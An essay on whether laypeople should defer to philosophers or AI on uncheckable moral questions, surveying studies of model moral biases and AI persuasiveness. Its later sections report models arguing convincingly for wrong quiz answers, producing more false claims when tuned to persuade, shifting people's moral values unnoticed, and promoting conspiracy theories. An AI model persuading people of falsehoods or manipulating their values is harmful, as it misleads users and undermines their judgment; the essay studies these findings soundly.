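Philosophers' distrust of each other doesn't by itself give laypeople a reason to distrust them. Howell points out that a leading physicist who accepted a colleague's solution to a major problem without checking it would be failing to do a physicist's job, yet the rest of us can still trust physicists. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay similarly suggested that in ethics, philosophers should insist on seeing things for themselves and let everyone else follow the consensus. But philosophers' checking, unlike physicists', usually doesn't produce a consensus. Without one, a layperson who wants to defer must first choose which group to trust, and that requires judging the question they hoped to leave to someone else.

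### Strong and weak moral expertise

Mintz-Woo distinguishes two senses of "moral expert". A strong expert reliably knows which moral views are true and can work out what they imply in practice. A weak expert knows which views are serious candidates and reliably works out what follows from each, but may not know which is true. In logical terms, a weak expert gives valid arguments, whose conclusions follow from their premises, and a strong expert gives sound ones, which are valid and also have true premises.

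Mintz-Woo thinks we should not credit philosophers with strong expertise. A political scientist or a literary critic might hold the correct moral theory just as often as a philosopher does. Even if philosophers did so more often, we would have no generally reliable way to find out. Weak expertise is much easier to recognise, because other people can check whether a conclusion follows. Philosophers also spend their time practising it.

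Suppose someone wonders whether to stop eating meat. A weak expert can explain that if suffering matters equally no matter who feels it, the case against factory farming is very strong, though the same principle may allow eating animals that feel nothing. The expert can also explain what a theory based on rights implies, and what each theory would require the person to say about other cases. Mintz-Woo calls each theory, together with its implications, a basket. The philosopher fills the baskets and members of the public choose among them based on their own values, so two sensible people may choose differently.

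How many views a philosopher should offer depends on who else is advising. Someone who writes a newspaper article defending vegetarianism can argue for that view alone, provided that others will argue for different ones. An ethicist who works alone with patients in a hospital should be able to explain several views, because the patients' values differ and nobody else will explain the views the ethicist leaves out.

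A layperson can reasonably defer to an expert of this kind. Frances Kamm, for example, is a philosopher famous for her work on trolley cases. In the comments on his essay, Schwitzgebel says that if he thought anyone who accepts killing one person in case A must also accept it in case B, and Kamm told him that a defensible principle separates the two cases, he would probably take her word for it. He is much less sure that he should defer to her on practical moral questions.

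So people would be wrong to ignore philosophers altogether. Someone who is sure that their views on abortion and animals are consistent should listen to a philosopher who says they aren't. But the defender of AI needs more than this for the analogy to work. A weak expert could tell the managers what functionalism implies about their conversational program, but not whether functionalism is true.

### What Eleanor is missing

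Even if everyone could recognise a strong expert, perhaps people should not defer to that expert on moral matters. The philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Without thinking about them further, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Many philosophers find something unsatisfactory about this, though they would see nothing wrong with taking the friend's word about the weather.

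Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can work out the conclusion from the reasons, find the reasons when told the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. If her friend is right, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong, but she may have no idea what to think about leather, eggs or oysters.

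Howell agrees that this matters but doubts that it is the whole explanation. He imagines Urkel, a trained ethicist who has no moral feelings or intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain, learns that it is, and works out everything else perfectly. He can explain and apply his views as well as anybody, yet something seems to be missing. Most of us would admire him less than Ursula, who cannot explain her moral views at all but reliably does the right thing and feels as a good person would.

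Howell concludes that beliefs taken on trust can be cut off from the rest of a person's character. A generous person notices when others need help, wants to give it and is glad to have done so. Someone who gives money because an app recommended it might do as much good. Their wish to do right is a virtue, but the act need not express generosity. Deferring may also stop people from developing the virtues they lack.

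Howell finds some kinds of moral deference more troubling than others. If you let someone tell you whether fish feel pain, and then decide for yourself whether to eat them, you have deferred only about a fact. If you ask a priest how your own commitments to honesty and to your parents apply to a difficult conversation, you are using the priest as a sort of moral calculator. The most troubling kind is letting someone else supply your basic values. This distinction matters here because not all uncheckable questions are about values. The managers could defer to someone about whether their program is conscious and still decide for themselves how to treat a conscious program. On Howell's view, that would be much less worrying than asking someone else whether suffering matters.

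### Do ordinary people share the worry?

In *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, Brick (2024) tested whether people outside philosophy react to Eleanor in the same way. In the first of two experiments, 451 Americans read about either an Eleanor who takes her friend's word and becomes a vegetarian, or one who thinks her friend's opinion through and reaches the same conclusion. On a five-point scale, people's feelings towards the Eleanor who deferred averaged 2.86, against 3.60 for the one who thought for herself. They were also much less inclined to say she was being true to herself (2.50 against 3.82).

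In the second experiment, with about 900 people, some participants instead read a version in which Eleanor asks her friend how to cook meat. Their average rating of her was 4.94 on a seven-point scale, whether she deferred or looked into it herself. Brick's analysis suggests that people disapprove of moral deference partly because it seems inauthentic.

The comparison has a problem, though, because the Eleanor who defers in the moral story asks her friend "rather than thinking further", and the cooking story has no such phrase. Some participants may have been reacting to her laziness. Brick also notes that people may suspect someone who defers of posing, or caring more about what others think than about their own values. That would be a reason to dislike posers, but plenty of people who take advice aren't posing.

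### The archer and the hunter

In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Ernest Sosa compared doing philosophy to archery. An archer wants to hit the target through their own skill, and a coach who guided the arrow would spoil the achievement. Sosa thinks philosophers similarly want to see for themselves why something is true. Historians are happy to let a colleague tell them when a dynasty fell, but few philosophers would be content to be told the answer to a philosophical problem.

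Schwitzgebel replies that it depends on why you are shooting. An archer in a contest should refuse the coach's help, but a hungry hunter whose prey is about to escape should accept any help available. Schwitzgebel thinks ethics outside the classroom is more like hunting, because treating animals well matters more than working out for yourself how to treat them. He still has some sympathy for Sosa's view, since understanding is valuable in itself, and a bully who apologises after noticing the other child's distress gives a better apology than one who is obeying a parent. But he doubts that these reasons are enough for someone who really wants to act rightly.

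Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues for deference on the grounds that if I act on my own judgment when someone else's is more reliable, I am more likely to wrong somebody. The fact that I reached my mistake independently would hardly console that person. As Sreenivasan reports the argument, working out the answer for myself can never be the best option when deferring is more likely to get it right.

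Sreenivasan's own argument does not require weighing understanding against risk. He imagines a poor cousin coming to town for a job interview. He could put his cousin up on the floor of a crowded flat, pay for a hotel he can barely afford, or ask a friend with a spare couch to host the cousin. He does not know whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. His friend Gina, who he knows is an excellent judge of generosity, says it doesn't, but he cannot see why she is right.

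Hills would say that he lacks moral understanding if he defers to Gina. Sreenivasan agrees, but points out that he will also lack it if he guesses or does nothing. Since he can't get understanding whatever he does, his lack of it gives him no reason to reject Gina's advice. If he could have understood the answer with a little effort, then perhaps he should have made the effort. But then his fault would be not trying, and he would be just as much at fault if he had guessed.

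This is convincing about the case Sreenivasan describes, but it leaves out what happens over many such cases. If he asks Gina every time a relative visits, he may never become a good judge of generosity, and he won't know what to do when Gina is away. One night on a friend's couch is no reason to worry about this. It would be more serious if most people handed most of their moral decisions to the same adviser, because there might be few people left who could notice when the advice was wrong.

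Enoch and Sreenivasan both start from a person who knows that an adviser is more reliable than they are. Sreenivasan stipulates that he knows this about his adviser, Gina. Their arguments show that people should often defer to a known moral expert, but don't help anyone find one.

### Which objections apply to AI?

A better reasoner might not share philosophers' biases. Researchers could give an AI the boxcar and disease cases thousands of times, in every order and wording, and developers could train it until its answers stopped changing. This would remove a source of error that affected the ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, but an AI can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Kant's mistaken conclusions about servants, for example, did not depend on the order in which he considered cases.

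Identifying a reliable source is as hard with AI as with philosophers, and may be harder. A layperson who cannot judge a philosopher's moral views can at least ask other philosophers, though their answers may be unreliable. If an AI's philosophy went far beyond anything humans could follow, every human would be in the layperson's position. People could still confirm much of its weak expertise by checking whether its conclusions followed from its premises, but they would have no similar way to confirm strong expertise.

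Making an AI more accurate would not answer the worry about taking morality on trust because, as Howell argues, relying on Google Morals would seem wrong even if we knew it was reliable. An AI that explained its reasons well might help more, because people who came to understand those reasons would no longer be deferring. This worry is also the easiest to outweigh. If the managers knew that an AI was more likely than they were to be right about whether their program was conscious, they would have a strong reason to defer to it for the program's sake, even if doing so delayed their own moral development. But they have no way of knowing whether the AI is more likely to be right.

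## Does it matter that human experts share our nature?

Carr and Dunn, the managers' two philosophers, have no track record on consciousness, but they are human. They feel pain, grew up among other people, and came to philosophy with roughly the same intuitions as the managers. For this reason, many people would trust a human philosopher over an AI, even if the AI reasoned better.

A preference for human experts over AI can rest on several claims. One is that the expert's mind works like the layperson's, so anyone who trusts their own mind should trust the expert's. Another is that the expert has to live with the answer. A third is that humans start out closer to the right answers in ethics, if those answers depend on what humans would think after careful reflection.

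### Trusting minds like one's own

Nobody can prove that their own mind is reliable without relying on it. If you check your memory against a diary, you have to trust your eyesight and remember that the diary is yours. The philosopher Richard Foley argued in 1994 that people therefore have to start by trusting themselves, and he made the argument at greater length in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001).

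Foley thinks this commits them to trusting others too. My faculties are much like yours, and we got most of our beliefs in similar ways, from parents, teachers and the people around us. If I trust the beliefs that these faculties and influences gave me, it would be inconsistent to give yours no weight. So the fact that you believe something gives me a reason to believe it, even if I know nothing about your track record, unless I have grounds for doubt.

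This kind of trust would be very useful on uncheckable questions, and part of the argument might extend to AI. A language model learns from human writing, so any opinions it has come from some of the same sources as mine. But its faculties are much less like mine than other people's are. Zagzebski, who makes a similar argument, says that consistency requires me to trust people who share my faculties, meaning virtually all other humans. Her argument wouldn't require me to trust an AI automatically, but having different faculties isn't a reason to distrust it. People trust pocket calculators, which have nothing like a human mind, because they have checked the answers.

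Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, doubts that the argument works even for humans. She points out that Foley's similarities cover only normal members of our own species, or perhaps only "those one went to school with". She thinks people learn whom to trust as they learn most other things, by using their own faculties to build up a picture of the world, including who is reliable about which subjects. Whether those people resemble them is largely irrelevant. If Fricker is right, trusting a human philosopher requires the same thing as trusting an AI, namely evidence that they are an expert on the question, and neither can offer much of that evidence on consciousness.

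Even if Foley were right, the argument would help the managers little. Carr and Dunn disagree, and the argument supports both of them because they are equally human. Goldman makes this point about all such default rules of trust. The argument also justifies trusting Carr only as much as the managers trust themselves, and they consulted philosophers because they didn't trust their own judgment about the program.

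A more specific worry is that some questions require a faculty that AI lacks. According to a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presume human feelings, and it is unclear how a language model could help anyone understand things it cannot "feel, see, hear, or care about". Adelstein takes seriously the possibility that an AI that has never felt pain might be unable to see why pain is bad, and that one that isn't conscious might never properly understand consciousness.

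Adelstein first replies that models trained on human writing will probably absorb human intuitions. Current models' answers already reflect the view that pointless, intense pain is bad. Someone born blind can similarly learn from sighted people which colours clash, but would struggle with a combination nobody had described. Many questions people want to ask an AI are also about new cases.

The second reply is that if philosophy requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do it. But to do that, developers would need to know which AIs are conscious, and that is one of the questions they hoped an AI would answer.

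### Living with the answer

The councillors of Eurajoki, who accepted a nuclear waste repository, were going to live near it. Someone who will suffer from their own mistakes has a good reason to be careful, but an AI may have nothing to lose from its mistakes.

Fricker's account of trust helps explain why people care whether an expert shares our nature. I might rely on my car to go another hundred miles because I know how much petrol is in it. This is simple reliance, which needs only evidence. But if you promise to water my garden while I am away, even though you don't care about the plants, I may rely on you because I expect my counting on you to motivate you. Patients often want this kind of relationship with a doctor. It is unclear whether anyone can have it with an AI, so a cautious person would treat the AI more like the car and ask for evidence that it works. Fricker thinks we usually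 need evidence to trust a person too.

Caring about the people who depend on you makes you try harder. That helps with a task you know how to do, such as watering a garden, or a question you know how to answer. But a philosopher could care deeply about a program and still have no way to find out whether it is conscious.

Human experts also don't always share the stakes. Aristotle defended slavery and was not a slave. Neither Carr nor Dunn will be switched off if the managers make the wrong choice. When experts do have a stake, it may bias them. Slave owners had a strong interest in believing that slavery was permissible, and people who enjoy meat have an interest in believing that eating it is fine. An adviser with no appetite might judge the question about meat more fairly, provided it had no other incentive to favour one answer.

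### Human-like philosophy

The claim about shared standards is harder to dismiss because it concerns what makes an answer right. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, develops it in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026).

Carlsmith describes philosophy partly as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People know what counts as honesty in ordinary conversation, but may be unsure what it requires in a very strange one. Philosophers who find that a general principle conflicts with their intuitions about particular cases revise one or the other until the two fit. AI developers have a similar problem, which they call out-of-distribution generalisation. They need to know how a system will behave in situations unlike its training data. Advanced AIs will often have to extend human concepts to new situations, sometimes ones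 that no human can understand well enough to help.

Suppose people want to know whether they may use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith doubts there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. People may still want it done in a particular way because that way is theirs, even if they couldn't say what it is. This is why he calls the philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct". If he is right, teaching ethics to an AI is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics, where any rational being might reach the same results.

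Carlsmith divides the task into capability, which means being good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposition, which means actually doing it. He expects capability to come eventually, since an AI better than humans at everything would be better at this too. For example, it would know how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new way of influencing someone. But it might not be guided by that knowledge. Similarly, a historian can know exactly how a medieval judge would have decided a case and still decide it differently.

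Carlsmith considers disposition the main challenge. Developers have to recognise the right kind of reasoning to draw it out of a system capable of several kinds. Forecasts are hard to evaluate before the events happen, but researchers can practise on ones that can be checked soon or already. Ethics never provides such feedback. He also suggests, more tentatively, that an AI may pick up an objectively good way of reasoning about a subject, if there is one, while learning other things. If human ethics is peculiar to humans, training on other subjects might not lead an AI towards it.

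He doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless, or that AIs need perfect philosophy to be safe. People often get philosophical questions wrong, and most of these mistakes are not permanent. He proposes training AIs on good examples of people reasoning through new cases, studying how AIs behave when they reflect on their own values, and using AI to help evaluate philosophy that humans could not judge alone.

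If Carlsmith is right about ethics, Carr and Dunn have an advantage over an AI, because nobody has to train them to reflect like humans. The size of that advantage depends on how much humans differ from one another. Kant and Bentham reached opposite conclusions about homosexuality, and Carlsmith grants that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy even on reflection.

Adelstein's suggestion that an AI could investigate what people would value is partly right, because people could check some of its findings. Researchers could ask an AI to predict how a group's opinions would change after three days of study, and then assemble the group and test the prediction. But they cannot watch humanity reflect for a thousand years under ideal conditions, and which conditions are ideal is a philosophical question. The suggestion also concerns only the AI's capability, and an AI that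 predicted our considered values perfectly could still base its advice on something else.

Humans have no head start of the kind Carlsmith describes on Adelstein's examples of God and the nature of time, where the answers don't depend on anyone's attitudes. The managers' question seems to belong with these, since the program presumably either feels something or doesn't, whatever people would conclude. Carlsmith is less sure that the human head start is limited to ethics. He suspects that when science changes our picture of the world, there may be no true answer about whether some of our old concepts still apply. If consciousness turned out to be one of those concepts, the way humans extend it would matter.

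### Errors that humans share

People with similar minds tend to make similar mistakes. The order of the trolley cases swayed both philosophers and other academics, and researchers could detect this only because it made their answers inconsistent. If all humans consistently made the same moral mistake, such an experiment would not reveal it, and no human expert would point it out. Adelstein says that people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't visualise it, and expects a superintelligent AI to be free of the standard biases. If so, we would have some reason to prefer an adviser less like us.

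But Adelstein also expects AIs to learn human intuitions from human writing, and they might learn human biases too. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of its four studies, 285 Americans and the models responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

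People often prefer to do nothing when acting would also have a downside, even if acting would help more people. In the dilemmas, the models leaned towards inaction more strongly than the people did. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias might say no to both "Should I tell my friend?" and "Should I keep it from my friend?", which amounts to recommending both options. The human participants did not have this bias. Both biases appeared again with everyday problems from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate. On the problems about the common good, the models were more altruistic than people.

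The last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The version trained only to predict text did not show the two biases, but the version its developers had trained further as a chatbot did. That further training was meant to make the model behave in ways people consider good. This is a small example of the difficulty Carlsmith describes, because the developers rewarded answers that people liked and got a way of answering that people don't share.

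The four models are now old, and others may have different biases. Researchers can also easily mistake an effect of the question's format for a moral view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's answers, and concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold. Cheung and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing several wordings of the same dilemma.

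Other researchers have found models that reproduce human tendencies more closely. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. Like people, the older OpenAI models that Garcia and colleagues tested judged it more acceptable to sacrifice someone at a distance than to push them to their death. It is disputed whether this is an error, since many philosophers think the two acts differ morally. If it is, a person who consulted these models would have had the error confirmed.

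### The same verdict for different reasons

The best models usually agree with people on familiar cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to several models and to five people from Central Europe, with three of the people answering each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's answer 88% to 89% of the time. The people agreed with one another about as often.

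The reasons differed more. All the people and models rejected "I stole this car" as a good excuse for not paying cash at a toll booth, for example. But two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose the label "morally wrong", apparently because of the theft. This was typical of the questions about excuses, where people's most common explanation was that the excuse was irrelevant (38%) and the three leading models' was that something was morally wrong (57%). People also mentioned promises much more often than the models did.

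Differences like these could matter in new cases, where two advisers who had always agreed might disagree. But the people did not agree much on reasons either. When they judged an ordinary act wrong, the sets of principles that two people chose overlapped by 42% on average, compared with 35% for a person and a model. The leading models' sets overlapped with each other by 69%. We also do not know that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer.

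Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar pattern in judgments of character. People and five models were given a story about a doctor who either reported a colleague's fraudulent billing or kept quiet. Both generally judged the doctor who reported it more favourably. But people did not think this doctor wanted to help others any more than the silent one did, and they suspected more hostility towards the colleague. Every model rated the reporting doctor's wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and most rated hostility little or no higher. The models therefore reached a verdict like people's while attributing different motives to the doctor. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because people may be too cynical about whistleblowers.

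An older experiment tested more directly how models handle unfamiliar cases. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, altered a few letters or words in 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed. People strongly condemned someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", with an average rating of −2.94, but were roughly neutral when the purpose was "to shave him" (0.48). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the two acts −3.90 and −3.82. It also condemned closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbour. Larger models may well avoid such mistakes, but the experiment shows how a model can match people closely on well-known cases without applying their standards to new ones.

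Models also reflect some people better than others. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' advice on real dilemmas with human judgments. When people disagreed strongly, the models did not capture the range of their opinions and relied on a narrower set of values. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes research that found models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other countries. So someone who hopes a model has absorbed human standards should ask whose standards they are.

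Some evidence about capability is more encouraging. Professional philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis of various moral dilemmas should cover, and models' free-form answers covered only part of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair because nobody mentions every consideration in one answer, so they asked the models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with about 70% for their free-form answers. In a larger comparison of 11 models, the models' checklists contained more than twice as many considerations missing from the philosophers' checklists as the other way round.

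Even tiny models captured more than 80% of the philosophers' points. This suggests that a model can fairly easily learn from human writing what humans consider morally relevant, as Adelstein expects, though it may also mean that the automated judge graded leniently. But listing considerations is only part of moral reasoning. A Kantian and a utilitarian could write the same list about the pigs and weigh its items very differently.

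### Human authorship as evidence

Schwitzgebel thinks the differences between human and AI thinking should affect what philosophers read. Daily Nous reported his argument that journals should reject papers written by AI, because expert human authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention. This "evidence about evidence", as he calls it, helps busy readers decide what to read, which details to check, and how far to let an author's phrasing influence their own habits of thought. An expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities that even the expert may not be aware of, but someone who merely approves an AI's draft is likely to let an approximate word pass.

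One commenter described giving a half-written paper to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and finding parts of the result hard to follow. The commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense after enough effort, but had no such confidence in Claude's writing.

Other commenters questioned the policy for journals. The philosopher Dale Miller suggested that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Someone replied that published papers vary widely, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than the reviewers. Eli Alshanetsky agreed that experts' word choices are valuable but pointed out that journals have no public way to verify who chose the words. A ban might therefore favour authors whom editors already trust.

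Schwitzgebel's argument is a reason to read human authors first, which is much weaker than a reason to believe them. Philosophers carefully read many papers whose conclusions they reject. The argument also depends on his view that human experts currently think better than language models, not just differently. If AIs became better philosophers than humans, then by the same reasoning a busy reader should start with papers written by AI.

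## Does it matter that human experts have limited powers of persuasion?

The managers could try to avoid deferring to an AI by accepting its answer about their conversational program only if its reasons convince them. Since people sometimes find bad arguments convincing, the managers should also ask, before accepting the answer, how easily the same AI could have convinced them of the opposite.

Human experts often fail to convince people, even when the experts are right. Their limited powers of persuasion can still protect listeners from experts who are wrong, as long as false claims are harder to argue for than true ones.

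### What being convinced is worth

Suppose an expert argues for a claim that you think is as likely to be true as false. This expert convinces you of 60% of the true claims they argue for and 20% of the false ones. Out of 200 such claims, half of them true, you would accept 60 true ones and 20 false ones. Since 60 of the 80 claims you accepted, or 75%, would be true, being convinced should raise your confidence from 50% to 75%.

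A far more skilful persuader might convince you of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Given 100 of each, you would accept 185 claims, and only about 51% of them would be true. You might feel just as sure as you did with the expert, but you would have learned almost nothing about which claims are true.

The difference lies in the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely you are to be convinced of a claim if it is true than if it is false. The ratio is 3 for the expert and about 1.06 for the persuader. Nobody can convince you of more than 100% of true claims, so anyone who convinces you of 90% of false ones has a ratio of at most 1.11. Even a ratio of 1.11 would only raise your confidence in a claim from 50% to about 53%.

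If either speaker leaves you unconvinced, the chance that the claim is true falls to one in three. But the expert would leave you unconvinced by 120 of the 200 claims and the persuader by only 15, so your scepticism would rarely help you with the persuader.

The skilful persuader may still be right. If you had other grounds for thinking it was right about such questions nine times out of ten, you should be 90% confident in its answer before hearing any argument. Finding the argument convincing would then raise your confidence only to about 90.5%, so your own reaction would be of little use as a check.

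A persuader's skill matters much less when people can check an argument rigorously, as mathematicians check a proof. Readers of philosophy rarely can, because they have to judge whether the premises are plausible.

### A quiz with known answers

Researchers can measure both success rates when they know the right answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for a quiz that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

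Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for in 88.6% of cases when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. The table shows what these rates imply for someone who starts from even odds.

| Persuader | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined expert | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 75% |
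| Imagined skilful persuader | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Paid humans in the quiz | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 | 71% |
| Claude in the quiz | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 66% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans, by about ten points when it argued for wrong answers but only three when it argued for right ones. Agreeing with Claude was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right than agreeing with a human. Quiz takers who worked alone were right about 70% of the time, so someone who ended up agreeing with Claude had slightly less reason for confidence than someone who answered alone.

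The quiz figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so they don't measure persuasion alone. The difference between 71% and 66% is also modest. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not beat the human persuaders overall, but like the first model, it was better than they were at arguing for wrong answers.

### How persuasive AI has become

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, where researchers can measure how far opinions move but usually can't say which opinion is correct. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. When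 GPT-4 didn't have them either, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result encouraged the idea that AI persuades by tailoring its arguments to each person. But in an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they had miscalculated one comparison, and that the difference between GPT-4 with personal information and GPT-4 without it was not statistically significant.

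A much larger study suggests that tailoring matters little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Personal information made the models less than one percentage point more persuasive. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more. So did using a second model to score at least a dozen possible replies and select the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time.

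The typical set-up moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move it by 15.9. That combination made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of about six, and 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, up from 16.0%. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

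Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with elite debaters, professional canvassers and ordinary members of the public. The researchers let the 56 debaters, who included four world champions, choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers, and 8.2 points further than members of the public. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

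The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours studying how it had beaten them. Human experts who argue in text are limited partly by how fast they type, which is unrelated to whether they are right, but their slowness also gives listeners time to think of objections.

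In these conversations, listeners were poor at telling good information from bad. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. False claims also made listeners feel just as well informed, so how much people seem to be learning from an AI is a poor way to judge it.

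### Persuasion on moral questions

Facts may matter less when the question is philosophical. Statistics wouldn't settle whether Carr or Dunn is right about consciousness, so an AI that wins political arguments by presenting a lot of information might have less of an advantage on philosophical questions. But two small experiments suggest that AI can change people's moral views.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that nobody may break, and the other favored whatever produces the most well-being overall. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one randomly assigned chatbot and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without help.

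The researchers measured separately how strongly people's judgments followed rules and how strongly they followed consequences. Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their attachment to good consequences, both large by the usual standards. Two weeks later they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the changes carried over to people's opinions about social and political policies.

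Nobody can calculate the two success rates for moral theories, as Liu and colleagues did for quiz questions, because nobody can confirm which theory is true. But if an AI is about equally persuasive when arguing for either of two rival theories, its likelihood ratio must be close to one whichever theory is correct. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this was roughly true of GPT-4o. The results are not decisive, because each chatbot strengthened one inclination without weakening the other. Participants may have come to appreciate an extra consideration without giving up any earlier belief. The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it can't show that a good philosophy teacher would have been less able to persuade people of both sides.

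Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could shift the same people's moral judgments in both directions. Fifty-three volunteers in Hong Kong rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. For half of the scenarios they discussed, a chatbot argued for more leniency if they had given a high rating and for more strictness if they had given a low one. On average, high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and low ones rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. Ratings hardly changed for the scenarios that people discussed with a neutral chatbot.

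The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to drift that way when people answer twice, so some of the movement might have happened without the chatbot. The researchers say their checks rule out this drift as the explanation, but the sample was small, and only 26 people had any ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice its influence.

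### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most suppose. We compare what others tell us with what we already believe, look for good arguments when the two conflict, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Most propaganda and political advertising changes few minds. When people do accept absurd rumours, Mercier thinks, they seldom make large sacrifices or take serious risks because of them.

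Some of the experiments support this view. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans but lost about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, because people were learning to discount a source that had misled them. After quiz takers had confidently resisted one of its false arguments, they followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before.

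They could learn this because they sometimes knew the right answer. The managers would have no such opportunity with a false argument about consciousness. Mercier's other safeguards are also weaker, because the managers have no firm beliefs about machine consciousness to test a new claim against, and their mistakes harm the program rather than themselves.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were similarly undecided. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. Nearly all of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard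 version was about as persuasive as this one in both directions. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

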